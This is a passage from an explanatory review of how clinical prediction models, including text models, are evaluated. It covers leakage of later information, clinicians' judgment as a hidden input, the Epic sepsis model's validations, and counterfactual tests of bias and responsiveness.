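| Bleeding under the skull with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
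| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 |

An odds ratio of 98 means that the code multiplies the odds of death by 98 if the other codes stay the same, which would raise a 2% probability of death to 67%. Brain death is legally death in the United States, so a model that uses this code has the outcome as an input. The two tree-based models relied most on palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Sinusitis and visual loss are unlikely causes of death, and their wide intervals suggest that few patients had these codes.

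The paper gives two death counts that should be equal, since each patient can die only once. The abstract reports that 8,573 of the 180,640 patients (4.7%) died during the admission, while the results section reports death in 8,417 of the 422,534 admissions (2.0%). The paper doesn't explain the difference of 156 deaths, which is too small to affect the AUROCs noticeably. The percentages differ mainly because patients have more than two admissions on average. For a model that makes one estimate per admission, the relevant rate is 2.0%.

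Ramadan's team checked how many published studies use such codes. They collected 100 studies with prediction models built on MIMIC, starting with the most cited from each year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes as inputs, although the codes are derived after discharge, according to MIMIC's documentation.

The AUROCs in all 37 papers may not be inflated as far as 0.97. If a study uses codes only to record diabetes and high blood pressure, staff mostly knew those facts at admission, so removing the codes may hardly change the model's AUROC. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 models without the codes. They also can't tell how common the practice is outside MIMIC, though they suspect it is at least as common with private data, which outsiders can't check.

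Some hospitals mark each diagnosis as "present on admission", but coders assign the mark after they have assigned the code, so it also reflects what they learned later. It is safer to use codes from earlier admissions, once they are final, or a dated list of the patient's problems, though MIMIC has no such list.

The result matters for text models because coders derive these codes from the notes. If a model predicts in-hospital death from a complete discharge summary, the text may already mention brain death or palliative care. Prompts that turn codes into disease names can also include information recorded after the prediction time. Cao and colleagues used such prompts to predict readmission within 15 days, but US hospitals have 30 days after discharge to enter the final diagnosis, so some of the codes may not have existed at the prediction time.

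### What hindsight survives in simulated admission notes

Timestamps cannot show whether an admission note cut from a discharge summary contains information from after admission. The doctor writes the summary at the end of the stay, so hindsight can influence which facts it includes. The sections that van Aken and colleagues kept for the 2021 task may also describe later events. The opening history may continue past the patient's arrival into the first hours of treatment. Some summaries record a second examination, at discharge, under the same heading as the first, so selecting sections by heading would keep both.

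The team filters out phrases such as "patient deceased", which is evidence that later information gets into these sections. The filter does not remove other sentences that the same doctor wrote knowing that the patient had died.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of test cases for medical AI agents, measured how much such histories reveal about the diagnosis. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was the first guess, or among the first five, in 2,748 cases.

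| Text used for the guess | First guess right | One of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 36.8% | 70.2% |
| History written in retrospect | 55.9% | 89.1% |
| The same history without diagnosis words | 55.8% | 87.8% |

Just over half of the histories contained a diagnosis word, and between 42% and 47% listed a procedure that staff had performed. Yet deleting the diagnosis words made almost no difference, so the remaining details must have been enough to identify the disease, and filtering out telltale words would have helped little.

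Rewriting the history with a language model didn't solve the problem either. The audit used a model to describe each patient's state before the hospital stay, and rejected 34.6% of the descriptions because they stated the diagnosis. Of those that passed, 46.9% still contained a diagnosis word. The first guess was right for 49.1% of these cases, compared with 35.7% when it was based on the chief complaint alone.

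There are some good arguments for using simulated notes. A history should contain more than a chief complaint, and the audit acknowledges that part of the gain is legitimate, since a patient's known cancer belongs in the history. Van Aken's team likewise found that most of the coded diseases already appeared in their admission text, mainly because the diseases were chronic or staff had identified them before intensive care. Doctors also checked the team's choice of sections. Earlier studies used progress notes from later in the stay, which have their own drawback because they already contain decisions made at admission.

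CORe's AUROC for mortality was 0.840, far below the 0.97 that Ramadan's team got from codes, which also suggests that the simulated notes leak much less information about the outcome. The comparison is rough because Ramadan's data include many patients who never needed intensive care and are easy to rank as low risk.

These replies justify using simulated notes to compare encoders when the differences are large. A small lead could come from one encoder being better at detecting hindsight in the text, and the AUROC on simulated notes is a poor estimate of how well a model would perform when patients arrive. A direct test would run the finished model on both the simulated note and a real physician's note from the first day, using MIMIC-III patients who have both. A large drop on the real note would suggest that the model relies on hindsight, although some of the drop would come from differences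 in style and length.

### Using SHAP to find leaking phrases

Researchers can also ask which words a trained model relies on and look for leaks among them. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, did this for 1,956 planned spine operations at one hospital. The model had to predict whether the patient would go home the day after surgery, as 438 (22%) did. The audit had four steps:

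1. The team fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a clinical encoder with a 512-token limit, on notes filtered by date but not by wording.
2. They applied SHAP to the training notes. This method estimates a token's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it, in many combinations with the other tokens, and averaging the differences.
3. They selected tokens that were among the most influential and also on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
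4. They replaced these tokens in the training notes with a mask and trained the same model again. The test notes stayed as they were.

SHAP showed that the first model depended heavily on "discharge", "dc" and words suggesting the patient would soon leave, even though every note had passed the date filter. The table compares the first model with the retrained model and with decision trees that used structured data.

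| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, before masking | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Notes, after masking | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Structured data | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

After masking, the model ranked patients slightly less well and found fewer of the next-day discharges, but its probabilities were closer to the outcomes, as measured by the Brier score. The authors interpret this as less reliance on words that leak the outcome. The evidence for this is thin because they give no confidence intervals, and a test set of about 390 patients would give each AUROC a margin of about ±0.05. They also acknowledge that they didn't mask the same number of random words for comparison, so the Brier score may have improved only because a model trained on text with missing words makes more cautious predictions.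 Recalibration might have improved it as much without removing any words.

The masking also left obvious clues. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow", so a reader can still guess the plan. But if the surgeon wrote that sentence before the prediction time, the model could legitimately use the plan. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot separate such planning from leakage.

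The rule for selecting notes may be a bigger problem than the words. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes written on or after the day before discharge. As written, this rule would keep five days of notes for someone who left on the sixth day after surgery. A phrase such as "third day after surgery" would then show that the patient had not gone home the day after surgery. Elsewhere, the paper describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid the problem. Readers would need the code to find out which description is correct.

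The structured model also needs checking because it relied mainly on procedure codes. Staff know the planned operation in advance, but coders may enter or correct the code after the prediction time.

A companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), combined word counts from the notes with structured data. This time the team also masked phrases such as "next day", "overnight" and "within 24 hours". Before masking, the best model found 51 of 70 next-day discharges in the validation set, with 17 false alarms. After masking, all three tree-based models predicted no next-day discharges at a threshold of 0.5, though their AUROCs were still between 0.89 and 0.91.

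Masking may not have caused this collapse, although the authors attribute it to masking and recommend choosing a new threshold. The published precision and recall imply that only about 4% of patients in the masked test went home the next day, compared with 22% before. With so few discharges, a model may never predict a probability as high as 0.5, even if masking had no effect. The Brier scores of 0.09 before masking and 0.02 after aren't comparable, because predicting the average rate for every patient would score 0.17 in the first set and 0.04 in the second. The AUROC of logistic regression also rose from 0.78 to 0.93, and removing words should not cause such a rise. Until the authors explain the difference between the two test sets, readers can learn little about the effect of masking from the second experiment.

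SHAP is therefore useful for drawing up a list of suspicious phrases. Someone still has to look up when staff wrote each one.

### Patients and notes the model has seen before

A model can also gain an unfair advantage from correctly dated text. The simplest case is when a patient has one admission in the training set and another in the test set. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* lists this as one of four recurring mechanisms of leakage.

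When a patient's first admission is in the training set and their second is in the test set, the effect on the score depends on the outcome being predicted. A model that links the two admissions through the patient's history can repeat the codes for diabetes and heart failure from the first, which raises the score for diagnosis prediction. The link helps less with predicting in-hospital death and can make predictions worse, because patients who die in hospital survived all their earlier admissions.

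Dividing the data by patient prevents this, and *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as the default for clinical notes. The paper also suggests searching for near-duplicates, because notes can share long passages of template or copied text. Researchers find the most similar training note for each test note, then plot the share of test notes whose similarity score exceeds each threshold. Showing the whole curve prevents them from picking a threshold that makes the overlap look small. Imanov's team demonstrated this only on synthetic notes.

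Preparing the text before dividing it into training and test sets is a milder form of the same mistake. For example, researchers should calculate the word weights in a bag-of-words model from the training notes alone.

Pretraining can expose an encoder to the test notes even if fine-tuning doesn't. DischargeBERT, one of the models in van Aken's comparison, was initialised from BioBERT and pretrained further on all MIMIC-III discharge summaries, including those of the test patients. A complete summary describes the outcome in words, so the network could in principle memorise which patients died, even though pretraining uses no outcome labels.

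| Encoder | Mortality | Diagnoses | Procedures | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.864 | 0.716 |
| DischargeBERT | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.871 | 0.717 |

DischargeBERT had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, leading by about 2 points on mortality, 0.7 on procedures and less on the other two. Memorising how test patients' stays ended might produce this pattern, but so might better knowledge of clinical language. PubMedBERT reached 0.843 without pretraining on any clinical notes, so a score this high doesn't require exposure to the test set. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pretraining the same encoder twice, with and without the test patients' notes.

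### A checking procedure

The order below puts the cheap checks first, since an error in an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Fix the prediction time.** Write down the hour, or the event that triggers the estimate, before choosing any inputs.
2. **Date every input by when staff could see it.** Ramadan and colleagues recommend the time of storage in the record. If a note could have changed after that time and the database has only the final version, exclude it or report results without it.
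3. **Remove codes and summaries from the same stay.** This includes codes turned into words. A discharge summary is a valid input only for predictions made after its completion.
4. **Compare the time windows.** The rule for selecting notes must be the same for patients with and without the outcome, and staff must be able to apply it without knowing how the stay ends.
5. **Look for overlap.** Divide the data by patient, search for near-duplicates, and list the text used to pretrain the encoder. If it includes test notes, repeat the test on patients whose notes the encoder has never seen.
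6. **Read the notes behind the best predictions.** Take perhaps 50 patients whom the model correctly gave a high risk, mark the most influential phrases with SHAP or a similar method, and check when staff wrote them. Delete text from after the prediction time. Keep text that was available, and record separately if it expresses a clinician's expectation.
7. **Retrain and retest without the suspicious text.** Remove it from both the training and test notes, and repeat the experiment with the same number of random words removed. Report the change in AUROC and calibration with confidence intervals.
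8. **Vary the input window.** *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) does this for structured data, with results for the first 24 hours, the first 48 hours and the full stay. *From Sentiment to Signal* instead recommends leaving out the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission. This can expose reliance on late phrases, but it also removes real signs of decline, and nobody can apply it to a current patient, so it belongs beside the main result.
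9. **Publish a statement of availability.** For each type of input, name its source, the timestamp used and the reason to believe that staff had the information by the prediction time.

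## Separating the patient's condition from the clinician's judgment

A model can pass every check for temporal leakage and still give doctors little new information. Suppose a doctor writes at 1 p.m., "Worried about sepsis, sending lactate," and half an hour later a model raises the patient's predicted risk. Using the note isn't leakage, because it was already in the record, but the increase may reflect only the doctor's worry.

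Phrases and orders like these are care-process signals, which help predict the outcome because they reflect what clinicians already suspect or are doing. A model learns to use anything that predicted the outcome in past records, whether it describes the patient's condition or a clinician's opinion.

### What an alert could add at each hour

Mr Reed, another invented patient, is on a ward after bowel surgery. He develops sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure.

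| Time | New in the record | What a correct alert could add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Routine check: pulse 98, temperature 37.9°C | A reason to examine him, since nobody suspects sepsis |
| Noon | Pulse 108; nurse's note: "Not himself, will check hourly" | A reason for a doctor to come sooner, though the nurse is already worried |
| 1 p.m. | Doctor orders blood cultures and lactate, a blood test used to look for sepsis | Some help in judging urgency |
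| 2 p.m. | First dose of antibiotics | Help with planning, such as reserving an ICU bed |
| 5 p.m. | Failing kidneys; doctor records sepsis | Nothing about whether he has sepsis |

A study that dates his sepsis to 5 p.m. would credit an alert at 1:30 p.m. with 3.5 hours of warning, although the doctor had ordered the tests half an hour earlier. Yang and colleagues split the warning time into two parts:

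alert to event = (alert to recognition) + (recognition to event)

For Mr Reed, this is 3.5 = −0.5 + 4, so all of the apparent warning comes from the time between the doctor's suspicion and the recorded diagnosis.

A model can have a perfect AUROC and still never flag a patient before the doctors suspect a problem. If doctors ordered a test for exactly the patients who later fell ill, a model that raised an alarm after each order would have an AUROC of 1.

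The noon entry matters most for models that read notes. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review by Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), reports that nurses often recognise that a patient is getting worse by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. A text model can therefore detect a nurse's suspicion before anyone orders a test.

### Better predictions without new knowledge

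Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients will develop sepsis. A doctor is worried about 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, and orders a lactate test for exactly these 170 patients. A model that receives only the orders would give the tested patients a risk of 80/170, or 47%, and the others a risk of 20/830, or 2.4%. Its AUROC would be 0.85 and its probabilities would be well calibrated, but it would not help the doctor decide whom to worry about.

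Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let W be the outcome, A the clinicians' actions, V the model's other inputs, B the clinicians' assessment and S the model's prediction. The mutual information I(W; A | V) measures how much the actions reduce uncertainty about the outcome once V is known. It equals the reduction in the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss when the model also receives A. If the actions carry no information about the outcome beyond V and B, then:

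I(W; S | V, B) = 0

The prediction adds nothing for someone who already knows the other inputs and the clinicians' assessment, even if including the clinicians' actions greatly improved the model's score.

The condition is strict. A doctor with 20 patients may not have seen the latest vital signs, and a model that combines the opinions of a nurse, a surgeon and a radiologist may use more information than any one of them has. The proof shows that a model can score highly while adding nothing, but not that any particular model does so.

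### Predicting outcomes from hospital charges

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much clinicians' actions reveal, using billing data on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The model received charges from the first calendar day and demographic and administrative details such as age, insurance and whether the admission was an emergency.

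For one heart attack patient, the charges include an ECG, two tests for damage to the heart muscle, aspirin and a bed with heart monitoring. These charges show that staff ran the tests but not the results. The data contained no laboratory results, vital signs or notes.

The team compared the model's AUROCs with those from a 2018 study by Rajkomar and colleagues, which used the full record, including notes.

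| Outcome | Charges and administrative data | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges model performed this well despite using data from a shorter period. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it used half an hour of charges, while the full-record model used 24 hours of data.

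Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may get much of their accuracy from what clinicians already suspect. They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous disease and gets a normal result. The doctor may rule the disease out, but the model continues to predict a high risk because the test was ordered.

The results don't show that the full-record models worked this way. The two studies used different patients and hospitals. Illness also causes both abnormal results and extra orders, so two models can reach similar scores from different evidence. The gap for mortality is also larger than it looks, because the full-record model put 5% of pairs in the wrong order, less than half the charges model's 11%.

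The charges model's accuracy does not come entirely from clinical judgment either. The team reports that demographic and admission details alone provided most of the predictive information. An 85-year-old has a higher risk of death regardless of a doctor's opinion, and a ventilator charge reflects failing lungs as well as a decision to treat them.

The study did not test models that read only notes, but notes mix observation and judgment even more closely than charges do. A note may contain both an observation about the patient, such as "the abdomen is rigid," and a conclusion, such as "concerned about a perforation." Even the observation may reflect judgment, if the doctor examined the abdomen carefully because something already seemed wrong.

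Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues want models that guide decisions about individual patients to beat the AUROCs they reported. Those AUROCs come from patients at 973 hospitals, so they are a poor standard for a single intensive care unit, whose patients are very different. A better test is to train a similar baseline on the same patients as the model being evaluated, using orders, admission details and perhaps the number of notes, but not their text. If adding the text barely improves on this baseline, there is little evidence that the model has learned more from the notes than it could from clinicians' actions.

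### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best evidence on timing comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses structured data rather than notes. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to hospitals, released it in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and its first version used antibiotics as an input.

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened.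 The gap between the two results therefore reflects differences in patients and definitions as well as timing.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined timing separately. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the highest score each patient reached before a given cut-off time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
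|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of a treatment plan | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The team counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate as signs of a treatment plan. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model's AUROC fell most when the team excluded scores from after the blood culture order, and least when they excluded scores from after the fluid order.

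Part of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because less information is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Having less data could therefore explain about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the remaining 0.06 or so may come from that model's reliance on clinicians' actions.

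The scoring method may also have lowered the results. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without sepsis stayed in the hospital for a median of 86 hours. If the method included scores from the entire stay for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to reach a high score, which could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

The first version also performed poorly in two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it detected 14.7% of sepsis cases there, with a median lead time of 0 minutes.

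Epic released an updated version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before the earliest antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

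Among the cases the model detected, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. The updated version also did better than the first on the same patients, so easier patients can't explain the whole improvement.

This is good evidence that a model can predict sepsis before clinicians order tests or treatment, but it has limits:

- **Missed cases.** The sepsis definition requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If clinicians never suspected an infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, so the study can't show whether the model finds the cases they miss entirely.
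- **Early cases.** The model has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. For this reason, Wong and colleagues excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of the encounters with sepsis, depending on the health system.
- **Live alerts.** Clinicians received the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that later defined sepsis. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the update, which makes a large effect less likely.

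Most of the alerts were also wrong. With the threshold set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### Four sources of concern

Yang and colleagues use such results to propose a framework for evaluating clinical prediction models. Their paper contains arguments and proofs but no new data. They distinguish four problems, one of which is temporal leakage.

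| Source of concern | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | Discharge codes | Use only what staff could see at the prediction time |
| Judgment enters the inputs | An unplanned lactate test | Test the model before clinicians recognise the problem |
| Judgment helps define or date the outcome | Sepsis dated to the first antibiotic | Explain how staff confirm and record the outcome |
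| Treatment changes the outcome | Early antibiotics prevent a death | State that the prediction assumes current care |

Removing orders from a model's inputs only partly separates the patient's condition from the clinician's judgment. If the outcome depends on what clinicians suspected, as in Epic's original definition of sepsis, a model without orders as inputs still learns to predict when clinicians will act. Suspicion can also affect vital signs data, because a worried nurse checks vital signs more often.

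### Recognition proxies

Researchers can't observe the moment when a doctor first suspects a disease, so they need a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands in for it. Yang and colleagues describe four kinds:

- **Documented suspicion**, such as "possible bile leak" in a ward note, is closest to the clinician's thinking. But staff may write it late or not at all, and software that searches for it makes mistakes.
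- **Investigations**, such as blood cultures or a CT scan, usually have clear timestamps. Some are routine, however, and don't indicate suspicion.
- **Treatment**, such as antibiotics or transfer to intensive care, is well defined but comes later.
- **Formal documentation**, such as a diagnosis code or complication grade, is easy to extract but may come days after clinicians recognised the problem.

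The choice of reference time can change how early a sepsis warning appears to be by hours. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the time given by Sepsis-3, a definition that many prediction models use as their label.

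Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy in advance and repeating the analysis with others. For a text model, a proxy based only on orders is too weak. If researchers cut Mr Reed's data at the 1 p.m. lactate order, the nurse's noon remark stays in the input, where the model can use it. They should repeat the test with the cut-off at the first written suspicion. For a mortality model, that cut-off could be the first note that mentions a poor prognosis or comfort care.

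### Why the cut-off changes the patients

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the drop in AUROC at a recognition proxy as the share of performance that comes from clinicians' judgment, because the cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain. A patient whose doctor orders a lactate test on arrival may have no earlier predictions and be excluded from the analysis. For other patients, the remaining predictions are made earlier in the stay, with less data and a longer wait until the outcome.

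In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the updated Epic model on 198,494 encounters without showing its scores to clinicians. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they kept only predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. When they instead kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75, but the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

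A likely explanation for the rise in AUPRC is that the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the analysis kept only patients who eventually had a lactate test, it lost many who were easy to rank as low risk, which would lower the AUROC. Sepsis would also be more common among the rest, which tends to raise the AUPRC. Reliance on clinicians' judgment can't easily explain that rise.

Researchers should therefore report how many patients and outcomes remain after the cut-off and, where possible, compare models on the same patients over the same horizon. To avoid changing the population, they can train one model with the suspected signals and another without them, then test both at the same prediction times. Even then, the second model's inputs may contain the same judgment in another form.

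A claim that a model detects a change before clinicians do needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge the patient's condition using only what was in the record at the time. For a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, the reviewers might see the observations, drain output and laboratory results available by 6 a.m. and decide whether recovery is going as expected.

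The reviewers shouldn't know how the stay ended or what the model predicted, and the sample should include patients with and without later complications. Researchers can then check whether the alert came after the problem was recognisable but before the proxy. This takes a lot of work, but researchers only need to do it for a sample of patients.

### When judgment is a fair input

A prediction based on clinicians' opinions can still help someone who doesn't know those opinions. A bed manager wants to know how many patients will need intensive care tomorrow, and it doesn't matter whether the estimate comes from blood pressure or doctors' notes. For staffing, logistics and planning, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on clinicians' actions. A palliative care team could use notes to find patients whose doctors expect them to die soon but haven't yet referred them.

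*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* argues for deliberately using signs of nurses' concern, partly because colleagues rarely look at the comments in which nurses document it. The resulting early warning system, CONCERN, uses patterns in nurses' documentation, such as how often they record observations.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a randomised trial, patients in units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays than those in units with usual care. The trial tested the entire system, including its display and staff training, so the predictions may account for only part of the benefit. Still, the result is strong evidence against dismissing a model because its input reflects what clinicians already think.

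Wan and colleagues also tested how well nurses' documentation and vital signs predict death or cardiac arrest, using 63,285 intensive care admissions. The F1 was 0.16 for a standard vital signs score, 0.19 for documentation frequency and 0.25 for both together. Some of the gain over the vital signs score probably comes from training, because that score used fixed points while the other two models learned from the data. They chose the models' input by counting back from death, cardiac arrest or discharge, so the results don't show how the models would perform on a ward.

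The strongest objection to using clinicians' judgment is that a model may miss the same illnesses they miss. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe an "awareness deadlock" in which a doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no lactate test, the model treats the missing result as a sign of low risk, and the low score reassures the doctor. One published sepsis model replaced missing values with −9,999, which for lactate is an impossibly healthy result. A text model could likewise treat a short note with no recorded concern as a sign of low risk.

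To avoid this, Prasad and colleagues built a model from age, sex and the vital signs that staff measure for nearly every patient on arrival in the emergency department. Its AUROC on test patients was 0.77. Adding the answers to three yes-or-no questions and information on other illnesses raised the AUROC to 0.83. Reviewers answered the questions from old records, but in practice, busy staff might answer them less reliably. These scores are lower than those of many sepsis models, but the predictions are available before a doctor suspects anything.

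### Removing clinicians' conclusions from notes

Researchers can test a text model's reliance on judgment more directly by deleting clinicians' conclusions while keeping their findings. Radiology reports are well suited to this because they usually separate the two. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes such a design for patients with liver cancer. The researchers prepared three versions of each record:

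1. The complete imaging reports and laboratory results from before surgery.
2. The same records without the conclusions of the 873 imaging reports, and with 124 specific diagnoses elsewhere in the reports replaced by "liver malignancy".
3. Only age, sex and laboratory results.

Comparing the first two versions measures what the radiologists' conclusions add, and comparing the last two measures what their findings add. The findings also involve some judgment, since a radiologist who suspects a particular cancer may look for its typical signs and describe them in more detail.

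In *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians made five versions of each of 40 cases by removing first the name of the diagnosis and then the strongest clues. This can show how much information a language model needs for a diagnosis, but it doesn't isolate clinicians' judgment, because the later versions also lack facts about the patient.

Both designs focus on diagnoses. For a mortality model, researchers would need to remove clinicians' expressions of worry, expected outcomes and decisions to limit treatment from the notes, but keep symptoms and examination findings. Two people should independently mark the phrases to remove, because they will often disagree about remarks such as "looks unwell".

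Deleting diagnosis terms is safer than replacing them with a placeholder. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, replacing the terms raised text classifiers' share of correct first guesses from 49.1% to 52.5%, while deleting them gave 49.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably revealed how often and where the doctor had named the disease.

Deleting a clinician's conclusions from a note still leaves the treatments that followed from them. CORe, the encoder from van Aken and colleagues, could predict diagnoses that the admission note didn't mention, but the notes also listed the patient's medicines. If insulin is listed, a doctor has probably already diagnosed diabetes, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model inferred the disease from symptoms.

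## Testing what a model relies on: edited notes and explanations

In a behavioural test, researchers change one thing in a note and record how the prediction changes. They can remove the clinicians' conclusions, or change the patient's age, a blood pressure reading or a single "no". The test works on any model that accepts text, even if its weights are secret.

Researchers can also look for an explanation of a prediction, such as a list of influential words or a paragraph of reasoning. A doctor can use an explanation more easily than a table of test results. But a convincing explanation may be wrong about what produced the prediction, so researchers have to test explanations too.

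### Changing age, gender and ethnicity in 9,829 notes

Van Aken and colleagues tested BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT, three encoders fine-tuned on the same simulated admission notes from MIMIC-III. Their procedure was:

1. Collect the phrases that the training notes use for a characteristic, such as the various ways of stating a patient's gender.
2. Make one copy of all 9,829 test notes for each value of the characteristic. In the "female" copy, every note describes a woman. A program changes the existing mention, adds one if there is none, or leaves the note alone if it already fits. For gender, it also changes the pronouns.
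3. Run the model on every copy and average its predicted probabilities.
4. Compare the average for each copy with the mean of the others.

For group i, with average prediction pᵢ and N other groups, the deviation is:

cᵢ = pᵢ − (sum of the other groups' averages) / N

CORe's average predicted probability of death was 0.239 for the female copy, 0.245 for the male copy and 0.229 for the transgender copy. The deviation for transgender patients is −0.013, which is their average minus the mean of the other two (0.242). All three copies describe the same illnesses, so the difference must come from the edit.

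| | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for mortality | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Average prediction, female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Effect of age | Almost none below 90 | Follows death rates in the training data | Small rise after 60, steeper after 90 |

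The models have nearly equal AUROCs but respond differently to age. BioBERT barely used age below 90 and still ranked patients almost as well as the others, perhaps because the chronic illnesses and medicines in the notes carry some of the same information. CORe followed the training data so closely that it reproduced many of the peaks and dips in the data. When predicting diagnoses, the models gave a higher probability of heart rhythm disorders at age 73 than at 74, which suggests that they learned separate associations for each number and did not treat age as a scale.

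All three models predicted a lower risk of death for patients described as transgender. The training data contained only seven such patients, and most were probably young. The models could therefore underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient. The average effect is small, at most 1.3 percentage points, but it doesn't show how much predictions changed for individual patients.

Mentioning any ethnicity also lowered the predicted risk of death, even for White patients, the largest group in the data. Part of this effect may come from adding any word to the note. A control copy with a neutral word added would help separate that from the effect of mentioning ethnicity.

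For diagnoses, PubMedBERT had the highest AUROC and was also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. CORe and BioBERT gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses when the note described the patient as African American. BioBERT also predicted fewer urinary tract disorders for men, but this difference is medically plausible and so not necessarily a fault.

The study tested one trained version of each encoder, so randomness in training might explain some of the differences that the paper attributes to pretraining.

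### Test patients with critical vital signs

Changing a patient's recorded gender should usually have little effect on the predicted risk of death, but a dangerous change in vital signs should have a large effect. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that use structured data. The study excluded clinical notes, so its results apply to text models only by analogy.

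The main tests used the 2017 benchmark, in which models predict death in the hospital from 17 variables over 48 hours of intensive care. The team started from five real survivors with healthy values. They replaced one or more vital signs for all 48 hours with values covering the range observed in the data, and left everything else unchanged. These and some smaller tests produced 177,507 artificial patients.

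The models failed to recognise 66% of the critical conditions. The table shows the share that three of them recognised.

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Recurrent network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Recurrent network that first processes each variable separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

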